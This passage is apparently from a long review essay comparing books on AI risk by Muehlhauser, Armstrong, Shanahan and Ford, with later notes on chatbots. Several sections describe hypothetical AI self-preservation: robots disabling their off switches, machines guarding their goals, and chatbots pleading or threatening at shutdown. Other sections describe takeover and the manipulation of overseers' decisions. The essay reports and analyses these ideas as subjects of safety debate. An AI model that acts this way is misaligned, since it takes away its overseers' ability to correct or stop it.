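| After a dozen more attempts: within ten minutes, seat her comfortably beside me, with no physical or mental damage | Thirteen firemen rush in. One brings her out unharmed, and the other twelve are killed or crippled |

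The next condition is that nobody else gets hurt. But sending anyone into a burning building carries some risk, so if no risk is allowed, no fireman can go in and the mother dies. The user therefore has to say how much danger to a stranger is acceptable to save her. The user also has to say how much it matters if the neighbours' house burns while the fire engine is here, and whether it matters if the mother is 40 or 95. These conditions have to be weighed against one another, and every new one changes the balance among the rest. That makes them harder to specify than a long list of forbidden acts, in which each entry could stand alone.

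Muehlhauser says people cannot finish the list because they do not have one. Nobody has the sentence "rescue my mother without maiming a dozen firemen" stored in their head. They see or imagine the firemen and realise they don't want them maimed. A user cannot imagine every outcome in advance, and a cleverer device would find outcomes that no human would think of, just as no chimpanzee would think of using a nuclear weapon. Conditions good enough for a weak machine could fail with a stronger one.

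He concedes that the list is finite in principle, because a complete map of someone's brain would determine every judgement they would make. But he concludes that in practice no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human value system.

The Outcome Pump makes his case look stronger than it is, because nothing steers it toward the ordinary way of getting a person out of a fire, which is to call the fire brigade. A machine trained on examples of how people carry out rescues would start there. The story warns well about systems that search widely for whatever scores highest on a stated goal, but it is a poorer guide to systems that imitate people. In 2013 it was not obvious which kind of system would matter more.

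### Nearly right

Muehlhauser also claims that leaving out one value can ruin everything, and he borrows three cases from Yudkowsky. In the first, a machine has almost all of human morality but lacks boredom, so it replays a single wonderful experience until the end of time. In the second, it gives minds the feeling of having made a discovery or found a perfect lover when they have done neither. In the third, it makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. When MIRI launched Armstrong's book, it said that getting one piece wrong, such as consciousness, might leave people with roughly none of the value they intended instead of 99 per cent of it.

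Whether that is true depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things make a future worth having. If their worth adds up, losing one removes about a tenth of the total, but if it multiplies, losing one reduces the total to zero. Consciousness plausibly multiplies, since a world with nobody in it to enjoy anything would have little value. Boredom is less clear, and Muehlhauser himself says only that some losses would be total. His examples also assume that the machine fixes the future for good. If people could still change its goals, they could add a missing value later, so the fragility of values matters most if Armstrong is right about power.

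In his next two chapters, Armstrong asks what people really want and argues that the answer must be exactly right. He concludes that programming a safe AI would mean solving "nearly all of moral philosophy", and that the machine would have to be much more moral than a human because it would have so much more power. Telling it to satisfy people's preferences doesn't help, because it could do that by making those preferences easier to satisfy. Keeping people in charge doesn't help much either, because they would hand over more and more decisions until they made only a few key ones, and a machine that could predict people could manipulate those decisions too.

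These chapters depend on two claims that Kaj Sotala, a researcher associated with MIRI, later distinguished. The first is that a machine can do harm without any hostility, because it does not care about something people care about. The second is that making a machine care about the right things is especially hard, harder than building AI itself. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) wrote that Muehlhauser and Helm's paper on machine ethics was flawed because it conflated them. The ebooks are open to the same criticism, because the examples of the spam filter and the burning building support the first claim convincingly but hardly address the second.

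For the second claim, Armstrong's main evidence is that philosophers have failed for thousands of years to define a good life. That failure shows how hard it is to write values down, but parents have never written them down either, and most children still grow up knowing not to kill people to stop junk mail. Muehlhauser would answer that children have human brains, which already provide much of what they need to acquire values. Neither ebook settles how much of this a machine could learn.

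In the ninth chapter, Armstrong complains that hardly any experts are working on the problem. He told The Next Web (2014) that he thought academics had published more papers on dung beetles, or on *Star Trek*, than on existential risk. This was only his impression, and it was about existential risk in general, but AI risk was just one part of that tiny field. Some newspapers made him sound more certain than he was. According to TimesLIVE's *Machines will take over and destroy us* (2015), he warned that people risked creating computers that "eventually will destroy us all". In his own article, he said it was uncertain whether AIs could become so powerful, and whether they would be dangerous if they did, but he thought both were probable enough to take seriously.

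### Muehlhauser starts with the reader

Armstrong gets to the Terminator on his first page, while Muehlhauser spends about half his book preparing the reader for the argument. Muehlhauser begins by describing how he grew up an evangelical Christian, lost his faith by reading about the evidence for it, and resolved to follow arguments to conclusions he might not like. One of those conclusions was Good's intelligence explosion.

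The next chapters are lessons in reasoning. Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, is a poor model of rationality because he is overconfident and keeps expecting other people to be as logical as he is. Probability theory sets out how far evidence should change a belief. Human minds did not evolve to think about AI, so a claim that sounds absurd may only be unfamiliar. Muehlhauser also recommends a game in which people who disagree about a word, such as "intelligence", must continue without it. He waits until after these lessons to argue that intelligence could go well beyond the human level and that no law of nature guarantees a good outcome.

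This is a sensible way to treat readers whose first reaction is to laugh, and Armstrong offers them little. But the lessons also apply to Muehlhauser. If minds are unreliable on unfamiliar subjects, readers have as much reason to distrust a confident warning about superhuman machines as a confident dismissal. Muehlhauser ends the chapter on values by saying that AI is coming and "we are not ready". After so many pages on weighing evidence, he could have told readers how likely he thought the disaster was.

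### Goertzel's objection

Goertzel reviewed *Smarter Than Us* in *H+ Magazine* on 28 February 2014, under the headline "Saving the World with Analytical Philosophy". He liked the writing. In a long extract in the comments on Amor Mundi's *GO FAI a Kite!* (2014), he calls the book an "elegant little booklet" and worth reading as a statement of one view of AGI. He was also relieved that it had little of the insider vocabulary common in MIRI's writing.

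But he thought some of its core ideas were "highly unrealistic". He understood Armstrong's plan to be that philosophers would clarify human values and express them formally, so that engineers could build them into an AGI before it became too powerful. On whether this could save the world, his answer was "I really doubt it!" His earlier work suggests one reason. He had written that real intelligence appears only where rule-like knowledge and brain-like networks interact, and anyone who believes that will doubt plans to put human values into formal rules.

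Armstrong replied in the comments on the review. He expected formal methods to break the problem into smaller ones, such as keeping an AI's goals stable, limiting its effect on the world, and giving it a correct idea of what a human being is. These methods might fully or partly solve some of the smaller problems, ideally in a way that would fit any AI design. He also expected them to show what remained unsolved and expose hidden assumptions in other people's proposals. Goertzel then added an answer to the end of his article, and Armstrong complained on LessWrong that he had already dealt with that point several times.

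The reply is easier to defend than the book, because finding a hole in a bad proposal doesn't require solving nearly all of moral philosophy. But it also gives Goertzel much of what he wanted, because the hoped-for results, partial solutions and a good list of holes, would not guarantee a safe AI. People close to MIRI also had other ideas. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, an essay on LessWrong, describes three options: solving all the philosophy in advance, building a machine that uses human philosophers' minds to find the answers, and understanding philosophy well enough to have the machine do it.

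### Learning instead of listing

Developers in 2026 build chatbots without programming in a finished moral theory. They first train a neural network on an enormous amount of human writing. People then compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second network to predict these choices, then adjust the first network until its answers score well. Some companies also write principles in ordinary language and have a model judge answers against them. Anthropic calls its document a constitution.

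This answers much of the ebooks' complaint. When someone asks a modern chatbot for help with spam, it suggests filters without having to be told not to kill anyone. It learned that unstated condition, and thousands of others that nobody listed, from text people wrote. Muehlhauser's claim that a mind that did not evolve alongside humans would not share their common sense now looks too strong. Goertzel was right that formal moral philosophy would not be the way to teach machines what we want.

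But Armstrong had foreseen part of this. He wrote that even a machine that understood the missing condition would have no motive to respect it, because "its motivation is its programming, not what the programming should have been". Training on human feedback rewards answers that people approve of, even though those answers may not be good for them. His machine that raises happiness scores by dealing with unhappy respondents is an extreme case of the same problem.

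The argument about learned values is older than the ebooks. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed teaching a machine to recognise human happiness, such as in smiling faces, and to pursue it. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* discusses Yudkowsky's objection that such a machine might work well during development but, once powerful enough, fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had imagined a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. Chatbots have strengthened Hibbard's case about what a machine can recognise, but they provide less evidence about what a powerful one would pursue.

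Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a smaller case. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI write that Musk wanted a truth-seeking AI and, by his own admission, got one that was "too eager to please and be manipulated". It sometimes answered as though it were Musk. The company eventually had to instruct it not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. The user of the Outcome Pump ends up in the same position, adding another condition after each bad result. Musk then proposed training new versions on cleaner data, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this will fix the underlying fault.

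Grok's makers could patch its embarrassing faults, so those faults are poor evidence that a future system will be impossible to correct, but they do show that learning has not removed the problem. MIRI's emphasis has shifted accordingly. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers grow AIs more than they craft them, and have very little ability to make them care about good things. In 2014, Armstrong saw the difficulty mostly as stating what we want. Developers can now state it in plain English, at any length, and be understood, but they cannot yet check that the trained system is pursuing what they wrote.

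Some of the philosophical questions are still unresolved too. A written principle that a machine should weigh risks to bystanders does not specify how many firemen's lives to risk to save one mother, so a person or a machine has to decide. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* considers ways to postpone such questions, including AIs that accept correction from their users while people spend thousands of years working out the answers. It argues that a long delay would be hard to achieve because developers compete and are difficult to coordinate.

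## Murray Shanahan: compare possible futures without forecasting

Muehlhauser stated as fact that superhuman machines would arrive this century, and Barrat thought they would probably wipe people out. Murray Shanahan declined to make either forecast. In *The Technological Singularity* he says the possibilities are worth working through now, whether the singularity is near, distant or never comes. In Imperial College London's *Professor of Cognitive Robotics, Murray Shanahan has recently published a new book* (2015), he said human-level AI could change human life so much that people should begin discussing the consequences early, however distant the machine might be.

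In 2015 Shanahan was professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. One of his earlier books, on consciousness and the body, had helped inspire the film *Ex Machina*, and he advised its makers on the science. He wrote *The Technological Singularity* for the MIT Press Essential Knowledge series, which publishes small-format, single-subject introductions by specialists for general readers. When he started the book, about two years before publication, few people, even in AI, knew the basic arguments.

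Shanahan warns against suggesting that human-level AI is just around the corner and against supposing that it will never happen. He spends much of the book on how engineers might build AGI and what sort of mind each method would produce.

### Copying a brain

One method, whole brain emulation, rests on the assumption that "human behavior is determined by physical processes in the brain", a line the physicist Sidney Perkowitz quoted in his *Los Angeles Review of Books* review, *Removing Humans from the AI Loop* (2016). If this is right, a machine that reproduces those processes closely enough will behave as the original did. Perkowitz pointed out that this leaves open whether the machine would have any inner experience.

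Whole brain emulation has three stages. First, scanners record every neuron (nerve cell) in a brain and every connection between neurons. A computer then repeatedly calculates how each neuron would respond to incoming signals and passes the results to the next neurons. Ordinary computers could do this, but Shanahan also sees promise in neuromorphic hardware, custom circuits that closely resemble brain tissue. Finally, engineers connect the simulated brain to a robot body or to a virtual body in a virtual world.

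In a 2017 discussion of Shanahan's book with Nigel Warburton in *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence Books*, the philosopher Paula Boddington said that a brain would not work the same way outside its body, partly because hormones influence behaviour. An emulation given eyes and limbs but no hormones might therefore act quite unlike its original.

Shanahan's example is the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, roughly a thousandth of the 80 billion in a human brain. He argued that existing computers could simulate that many neurons, but that engineers lacked a map of the mouse's brain. Once they had an artificial mouse brain, they could enlarge it and add parts that mice do not have, such as a module for language. He thought the artificial brain would "kick-start progress toward human-level AI", although he admitted that the later steps relied on breakthroughs nobody could yet specify.

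Mapping the brain's connections proved a large obstacle. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a later estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people then check the software's tracing of the connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole job could take 17 years.

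The checking alone costs $100 to $300 per neuron, which would come to $8 trillion to $24 trillion for a map of a human brain. Better tracing software could greatly reduce this cost, but then emulation would depend on progress in ordinary AI, which might reach AGI first. A wiring map also leaves out much of the chemistry that affects how neurons respond.

*Uploads and Emulations*, a blog post accompanying a book on virtual humans, is sceptical of emulation for a simpler reason. Its writers saw nothing to suggest that anyone could do it. They preferred Shanahan's other route, "Engineering AI".

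### Building a mind from scratch

Engineers on this route ignore the brain's wiring and build something that does the same job. The machine needs a model of the world, learned from data, that predicts what would happen if it took a given action. It also needs a method for choosing between actions, based on a reward function, which is a rule that scores every outcome. For each action, the machine multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

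Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel early and 8 for delivering it on time. If it takes a fast road, it has a 90 per cent chance of being early and otherwise earns nothing, so that road is worth 9 points on average. A slow road always gets it there on time and is worth 8, so the robot takes the fast one. A better model of the world would improve the robot's estimates of the chances, but it would still earn 10 points for an early parcel and 8 for one on time.

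Shanahan considers making such a machine safe by writing moral constraints into the reward function. Any action that broke one would have such a large negative value that the machine would never choose it. He says this sounds like a good idea but is surprisingly difficult to implement, and the delivery robot illustrates one reason. If the penalty for injuring somebody were a million points and either road carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of an injury, the robot would lose 10 points on average by taking either road. That is more than either delivery is worth, so it would stay in the garage. If the penalty were 100,000 points, the robot would go out again, but it would also accept a job worth 200,000 points that was certain to injure somebody.

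Somebody therefore has to define what counts as an injury and decide how much risk to strangers a delivery justifies, as the user of Muehlhauser's Outcome Pump had to decide about the firemen. Shanahan reaches the value specification problem through engineering and does not rely on philosophers' failure to agree about the good life.

### What each machine would want

Shanahan's two routes matter for risk because they give a machine its motives in different ways. An emulation of a particular woman would start with her affections, her fears and her sense of right and wrong. People have long experience of dealing with minds like that. An engineered machine would get its motives from its reward function, and those motives and the rest of its mind might be unfamiliar to people.

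Shanahan had already argued in his 2012 article *Satori Before Singularity* that human thinking has a built-in commitment to dividing the world into a self and everything else, and that an AI without our biological heritage could overcome it. Such an AI might not fear death as people do. But it could still have reason to keep itself running if it maximised a reward, as Omohundro's chess robot does.

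So emulation looks safer, but the case for it has weaknesses. Barrat's objection to Kurzweil, that people are not reliably safe either, applies to a copied person too. Also, the path Shanahan describes in most detail starts with a mouse brain rather than a person's. A mouse brain with a thousand times more neurons and a language module would not have had a human childhood, and there is little reason to expect it to have a human conscience.

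*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence and the Importance of Nanoscale Neural Probes* (Eth, 2017) treats designs like this as a separate route, neuromorphic AGI, which is based only loosely on the brain. That seems right, since a faithful copy's safety comes from its fidelity to the original.

Even a faithful copy of a person's brain might not stay faithful. Shanahan points out that engineers could tune the reward function of a brain-like AI so that it didn't mind going without meals or sleep. Many corporations, he writes, would see a "willing intellectual slave who never eats or sleeps" as the perfect employee, especially if it needed no wages. Each change of this kind would make the emulation more profitable, but also less like the person whose motives had made it seem safe.

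Shanahan thinks human-level AI would "almost inevitably" lead to superintelligence, partly because electronic signals take nanoseconds while the brain's take milliseconds. A simulated person who thought a million times faster would live through a year in about 32 seconds. The real speedup would be far smaller, because simulating a single neuron takes many electronic steps. But a person who could think for a month before each of their opponents' replies would be formidable even without being any cleverer.

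### Copying and pausing a person

Shanahan also asks what people might owe to the machine, a question that the books by Barrat, Muehlhauser and Armstrong mostly leave out. Armstrong set consciousness aside, and Muehlhauser discussed it only as something a good future must include. Barrat was interested in whether engineers could confine the Busy Child, not in whether it would be ethical to do so.

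Shanahan asks whether an AI organized very much like a brain would also have feelings and, if so, how it would feel knowing that engineers might copy it and later destroy some of the copies. He also asks whether such a machine could be responsible for what it did, and whether it should have rights and freedom to act. Boddington admired how Shanahan turned the thought experiments of the philosophers Bernard Williams and Derek Parfit into practical questions.

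If engineers emulated the brain of a translator called Anna after her death and then copied the emulation, both Annas would remember agreeing to this and think of the same man as their husband. Williams had argued in the 1950s that if two men each seemed to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, they could not both be Fawkes, because he was only one man. Parfit thought identity mattered less than people suppose. In his view, what matters is that somebody carries on Anna's memories, plans and character, and two people can do that.

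Neither answer settles what a government should do. The two Annas could divide her savings, but giving each a vote would let a rich candidate win an election by copying supporters. If they had to share one vote, they could not cast it once they disagreed, as they probably would after a year of separate lives. A country that recognised emulated people would have to restrict copying or give up the rule of one person, one vote.

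Deleting a copy is also worse the longer the copy has lived. Deleting the second Anna a minute after making her erases a minute of experience, but deleting her after ten years erases a person whose friends and work the first Anna has never known. On Parfit's view, the early deletion looks almost harmless, rather like forgetting a minute, though the second Anna might well object to it.

Pausing an emulation looks milder. If engineers stopped one on Monday and restarted it on Friday, it would notice only that the date had changed, as after a general anaesthetic. Whether they had harmed it would depend on whether it had agreed and what it had missed. If Anna were paused for fifty years, she would lose everyone she knew. If nobody planned to restart her, the pause would differ from killing her only in that someone could still decide to do so.

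These cases matter more for safety than Shanahan's reviewers noticed. Developers control a risky program by pausing it, resetting it and testing copies of it, and each of these may wrong somebody if the program is a person. An emulation might have more trustworthy motives than an alien machine, but also a stronger claim to be left alone. People might have fewer scruples about controlling an alien machine, but also less idea whether it could suffer. That uncertainty remains. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) examines ten features that might be essential to consciousness and calls his overview of the subject sceptical.

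### Is comparison enough?

Reviewers mostly liked the book's restraint. *Library Journal* called it an "evenhanded primer", and Boddington recommended it to readers who could not judge between predictions of robot slavery by 2035 and assurances that all was well. John Wyatt, reviewing it in 2020, found it thoughtful and well informed but felt it steered between realistic forecasts and something like science fantasy.

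Perkowitz reviewed Shanahan's book with *Machines of Loving Grace*, John Markoff's history of robots and computers designed to replace or assist people. He praised the clear explanations and said the two books raised more questions than they answered. He thought Shanahan gave little reason to expect superintelligence in our lifetime, and concluded there was "no need to panic quite yet".

One objection to this approach is that a reader who finishes a careful comparison of futures may still not know whether to worry, campaign or do nothing. Perkowitz took the absence of a forecast as permission to relax. Shanahan could reply that a false date would serve readers worse. He could add that the questions about reward functions and personhood are the same whether AGI comes in 2040 or 2090, and that people who have thought about them beforehand will recognise a dangerous design.

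He is also less neutral than the objection implies. He says human-level AI would almost inevitably lead to superintelligence, and he expected mouse-level AI in the near term. He thinks more brilliant minds, human or artificial, are the best hope against climate change, poverty and incurable disease. He calls the chance of AIs turning monstrous slim, but thinks the stakes are too high to ignore it.

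Refusing to forecast causes trouble here because "slim" could mean very different probabilities. A 1 per cent chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify a very large effort. A one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000, fewer than many ordinary dangers cause. Shanahan's case for discussing the subject works with either figure, but anyone deciding how much to spend on it, or which of his scenarios to prepare for first, needs at least a rough probability, and the book doesn't supply one.

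### Chatbots as role-players

Shanahan joined DeepMind in 2017, after the book, and Imperial College London lists him as both a professor and a principal research scientist at DeepMind. In 2018 he still saw no need to panic, because he thought AGI would require several conceptual breakthroughs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, came later and don't fit neatly into either of his routes.

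In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe a large language model as a disembodied neural network that learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in human writing. A person instead learns to speak by living in a body among other people who share the same world. The model can still produce conversation that feels like talking to somebody.

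They propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Users can then apply everyday language about minds to the character, saying that it is angry or wants something, without claiming that the network has human feelings. Shanahan had worried about such language in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), because people who take it too literally exaggerate how similar these systems are to humans. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), a short set of clarifications, he notes that the role-play framing lets people use such language "with a degree of impunity".

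This revises the two-route picture. In 2015 the natural place to look for a human-like mind was a machine that copied the brain. Language models contain no such copy and learned human ways of talking from text. A machine can therefore have alien workings and familiar behaviour, so a reassuring manner is poor evidence of what drives it. The picture still fits how language models are trained, which combines a learned model with a reward, much as Shanahan's engineering route does. A language model learns a great deal about how the world works, and developers then adjust it with a score for good answers.

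Role-play is another possible source of dangerous behaviour. When a user says they will shut a chatbot down, it might plead or threaten because characters in stories do, without having worked out that survival serves a goal. Even if the chatbot is only playing a part, it could do harm if it can also send emails or move money.

It also changes how much we can trust what a machine says about itself. If an emulation of Anna begged her engineers not to delete her, they would have some reason to believe her, because her words would come from a copy of the process that makes people beg. A chatbot could produce the same words because they fit the character it is playing. Shanahan returned to the question in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), which is about whether it could ever make sense to call such characters conscious. If they were conscious, the puzzle about copying would be harder than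 in Anna's case, because one network can play thousands of characters at once, and it isn't obvious whether the person would be the network, the character or the single conversation.

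## Martin Ford: ask the people who build AI

Martin Ford, a futurist who had already written a bestseller about automation and jobs, asked 23 well-known people in the field to estimate when AGI would arrive, which Shanahan had declined to do. In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford noted that the loudest warnings about superintelligence came from public figures who were not AI experts, such as Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Henry Kissinger. He wanted to hear from the experts, whose opinions he thought deserved "significant weight" even though nobody could predict the future.

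### How Ford ran the interviews

An editor at Packt, the publisher, proposed the book in late 2017. Ford held the conversations between February and August 2018, and nearly all lasted at least an hour. Packt's team transcribed and edited them, then sent each speaker the text to revise or expand. Ford asked everyone about the effect of AI on jobs, the path to AGI, and the risks.

The speakers could correct their words, so the book records what they were willing to stand behind. They could also remove anything awkward for an employer, and seven of the 23 had worked for Google or its parent company.

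The book cannot show what AI researchers in general believed. Ford admitted that his choice of speakers was subjective, though he expected anyone who knew the field to pick many of the same names. People who become famous for building AI usually think it is worth building. Ford also invited Bostrom, a philosopher, so that the book would cover loss of control properly, so counting the speakers for and against is pointless. Nineteen of the 23 speakers worked in the United States and four in Canada or Britain. None worked in China, although Ford asked several of them about a race with China.

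Ford's questions varied too. He asked Yoshua Bengio about the fears of Musk and Hawking, and argued Bostrom's case to Yann LeCun at some length. His questions to Geoffrey Hinton about risks covered jobs, weapons, privacy and international rivalry, but not machines escaping control.

### Jobs and the route to AGI

Ford expected automation to increase inequality and perhaps unemployment. Bengio agreed this danger was real and wanted experiments with a basic income, a regular payment to everybody. LeCun expected work to change but not disappear, and thought people would pay more for anything made or done by a human. Hinton said the outcome would depend on whether society shared the gains fairly.

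They disagreed more sharply about how to build AGI. Hinton thought neural networks would be enough. Some researchers wanted to combine them with older, logic-based programs, which he compared to using an electric motor to inject petrol into an engine. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* reported that few of the people Ford interviewed expected deep learning to reach human-level intelligence by itself. But many wanted the next step to be machines that learn by exploring, as children do, without thousands of labelled examples. LeCun said that a person learns to drive in about 15 hours, whereas a machine that learns by trial and error would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times.

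This technical dispute affected the one about risk, because people who thought AGI still needed several unknown breakthroughs had less reason to worry about controlling it.

### Russell and Bostrom

Stuart Russell, like Armstrong, feared that machines more intelligent than people could take control from them. He had collected 25 to 30 arguments for ignoring the problem and thought none of them made sense. One was that people could always switch the machine off. Russell compared this to saying that AlphaZero is easy to beat at Go because you only have to put your pieces in the right places.

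Russell thought AI researchers had made a basic mistake in how they defined intelligence. They call a machine intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and then they supply the objectives. A sufficiently clever robot told only to fetch coffee would disable its off switch, for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot. Russell proposed building machines that stay unsure what people want. If the owner reaches for the switch, such a machine has evidence that it was about to do something she would dislike.

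He told Ford that, in a simplified mathematical model, the machine's incentive to let itself be switched off depends directly on its uncertainty. As an invented example, suppose a robot has a plan that is worth 10 points if its owner would like it and minus 30 if she would hate it. The robot can go ahead with the plan, or it can let her switch it off, so that she stops a bad plan and the result is zero.

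| Robot's estimate that she would like the plan | Average value of going ahead regardless | Average value of leaving her the switch | Advantage of leaving the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The advantage of leaving the owner the switch disappears as the robot becomes certain, as Russell said it would. It can disappear sooner if the owner makes mistakes. Suppose she stops one good plan in 20. When the robot is 90 per cent certain, it still does better by leaving her the switch, scoring 8.55 points against 6 for ignoring her. At 99 per cent, it scores about 9.4 by leaving her the switch and 9.6 by ignoring her. A robot that trusted its own judgement more than its owner's would therefore have a reason to disable the switch before it was certain. Engineers would have to keep it uncertain enough to leave the switch alone, even as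 it learned more about her.

Russell was fairly optimistic that they could, partly because companies have a commercial reason to try. A household robot that cooked the family cat, because it hadn't learned that a cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value, would end the industry. But this commercial pressure only works on faults that customers can see. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI runs a paperclip factory, and the factory's owner is delighted as it improves. The problem appears only when the AI becomes clever enough to see that it could make more paperclips by taking control away from people.

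Like Barrat, Bostrom stressed that such a machine would not hate anyone. Ford asked why it wouldn't simply change its objective, as people often do. Bostrom answered, as Omohundro had, that a machine has reason to guard its existing goals. Humans are different, Bostrom said, because we have no single goal that governs the rest, and a change in hormones can alter what we value.

He conceded that a machine at roughly human level might accidentally scramble its goals while trying to improve itself. This exception matters because the first AGI would be about that capable, so its makers could not rely on its goals staying fixed, even if they had got them right.

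Bostrom was less of a campaigner than his reputation suggested. He thought public concern had served its purpose by drawing researchers into the field, which did not need more alarm. He also thought talk of a race could push cautious people aside, and he saw nothing useful for governments to do about superintelligence yet. Above all, he wanted the leading developer to be far enough ahead to stop for six months or a couple of years and check its system before making it superhuman.

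### The people who were not worried

LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the most detailed case against Bostrom. He first said that the desire to take over the world goes with testosterone, not intelligence. Ford pointed out that this answers the Terminator films but not Bostrom, whose paperclip machine seeks control only as a means to its goal. LeCun replied that people clever enough to build AGI would hardly begin by telling it to make as many paperclips as possible.

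LeCun had a better argument about where goals come from. Humans have a few built-in drives, such as eating and reproducing, but learn most of their values. He thought engineers could train machines to behave well, much as parents teach children right and wrong, without writing down a perfect goal in advance. He compared worrying about control to worrying about brakes and seat belts before anybody had invented the engine.

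LeCun also rejected the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion. He agreed that better machines would help design still better ones, but he expected friction at every stage and thought any physical process eventually runs into limits, if only by exhausting its resources. He said that if an AGI did become dangerous, people could build a specialised AI to destroy it, noting that viruses can kill us even though they are extremely stupid.

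Chatbots have since supported part of the claim about learned values. The comparison with brakes is weaker. If an early car crashes, engineers can fit brakes to the next one, but if a machine took control, they might not get a second attempt. LeCun's argument therefore depends heavily on his claim that progress will be gradual. People would also have to build the specialised hunter before they needed it, and be able to control it.

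Bengio, who with Hinton and LeCun had kept neural network research alive when most of the field dismissed it, called the takeover scenario "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He said it did not fit how people built AI at the time. He was glad some people studied it, but thought it distracted from killer robots, political manipulation and biased software, which governments could act on immediately. He said things might be different in a few decades and that he had "no idea".

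Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, judged AI by what robots could do. Raschka (2020), in *Book Review*, highlighted his remark that nothing yet built was anywhere near as good as an insect, so he did not fear superintelligence "anytime soon". Axios reported that he expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by 2029. Andrew Ng, who led AI work at Google and Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled leading American researchers in 2016, most of whom put superintelligence more than 25 years away.

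These four men were talking mainly about timing, while Russell and Bostrom were arguing about what would happen if machines surpassed people, whenever that might be. Someone can consistently believe that superintelligence would be dangerous and that it is a long way off. Only LeCun gave Ford a substantial argument that superintelligence would be safe when it came.

### Hinton and Hassabis

Hinton thought AI was a much smaller threat to human existence than nuclear war or a disgruntled graduate student making a virus that is contagious, lethal and slow to show symptoms. He said people should worry about those threats instead of "ultra-intelligent systems". He did not explain why such systems would be safe, but he expected neural networks to take a long time to reason as well as people. He also doubted that anyone would build a single general-purpose machine like the android Data in *Star Trek*.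 He pictured communities of systems that each learned from different data and taught one another. This is not clearly reassuring, since a community of machines could be harder to supervise than one.

Hinton had doubts about AGI, but Demis Hassabis was trying to build it. Hinton said the two of them simply had "different predictions about the future". Hassabis ran DeepMind, which Ford called the largest and best-funded project aimed specifically at AGI. DeepMind also had a safety group, which Bostrom said worked with his institute in Oxford.

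The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson praised Bostrom's thoughtfulness but accused Musk of spreading fear. Yet he also said that humans would go extinct unless they enhanced their minds, and he wanted AI to help them do it. He had put $100 million into Kernel, a company developing devices that connect brains to computers, so he had a financial interest in that conclusion.

The group divided differently over weapons, and people's views on superintelligence did not predict what they feared in the present. Russell warned that five people in a control room could launch ten million armed drones that chose their own targets. Bengio and Hinton, who were not worried about superintelligence, also wanted international action against such weapons. Bostrom was less sure what a treaty should ban. He doubted that it would help much if a 19-year-old in Virginia had to press a red button whenever he saw an instruction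 to fire on a screen. LeCun completely disagreed with Russell and expected armies to use AI for precise strikes, perhaps even non-lethal ones.

### Eighteen guesses

Ford asked everyone for the year by which AGI would be at least 50 per cent likely. Five declined. Of the 18 who answered, only Ray Kurzweil (2029) and Brooks (2200) let him publish their guesses under their names.

| Year | Years from 2018 | Number of guesses |
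|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 11 | 1 |
| 2036 | 18 | 1 |
| 2038 | 20 | 1 |
| 2040 | 22 | 1 |
| 2068 | 50 | 3 |
| 2080 | 62 | 1 |
| 2088 | 70 | 1 |
| 2098 | 80 | 2 |
| 2118 | 100 | 3 |
| 2168 | 150 | 2 |
| 2188 | 170 | 1 |
| 2200 | 182 | 1 |

Ford gives the mean guess as 2099. The median is 2093, halfway between the ninth guess (2088) and the tenth (2098). A few very late guesses raise the mean, which falls to 2076 without the four of 2168 or later. But removing only late guesses biases the mean towards earlier dates. If the four earliest are removed as well, the mean of the remaining ten is 2092, almost the same as the median. The middle of this group expected AGI near the end of the century.

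Five people declined to answer, which adds to the uncertainty. The median for the whole group would have been 2068 if all five had privately expected AGI very soon, and 2118 if all five had expected it very late.

The guesses are also less precise than they look. Thirteen of them are a multiple of ten years from 2018, and three more are round calendar years (2040, 2080 and 2200), which leaves only 2029 and 2036. Someone who said "a hundred years" probably meant a very long time, not that 2118 was likelier than 2110. Because most guesses are anonymous, nobody can check whether the people who worried about control also expected AGI sooner.

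Ford noted that most other surveys gave dates between 2040 and 2050, while only four of his 18 guesses were that early. He advised anyone hoping to see a thinking machine to look after their health. He observed that the other surveys were larger and might have included people from outside AI research, but he did not claim that his smaller and more distinguished group was right. Dates from any of these surveys may not predict much.

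### What reviewers made of the disagreement

Ford told Axios that his main conclusion was that AI is "an unsettled field" and "not like physics". Reviewers mostly treated this as a merit of the book. Mind Matters' *What Are the “Architects of Intelligence” actually designing?* quotes Evan Ackerman of *IEEE Spectrum*, who wrote that the areas of disagreement best defined the state of AI and that a summary could never have captured them. It also quotes James Vincent of *The Verge*, who noticed that people who had built their careers on neural networks tended to expect future progress to come from neural networks, while experts in other methods thought those methods would be needed too.

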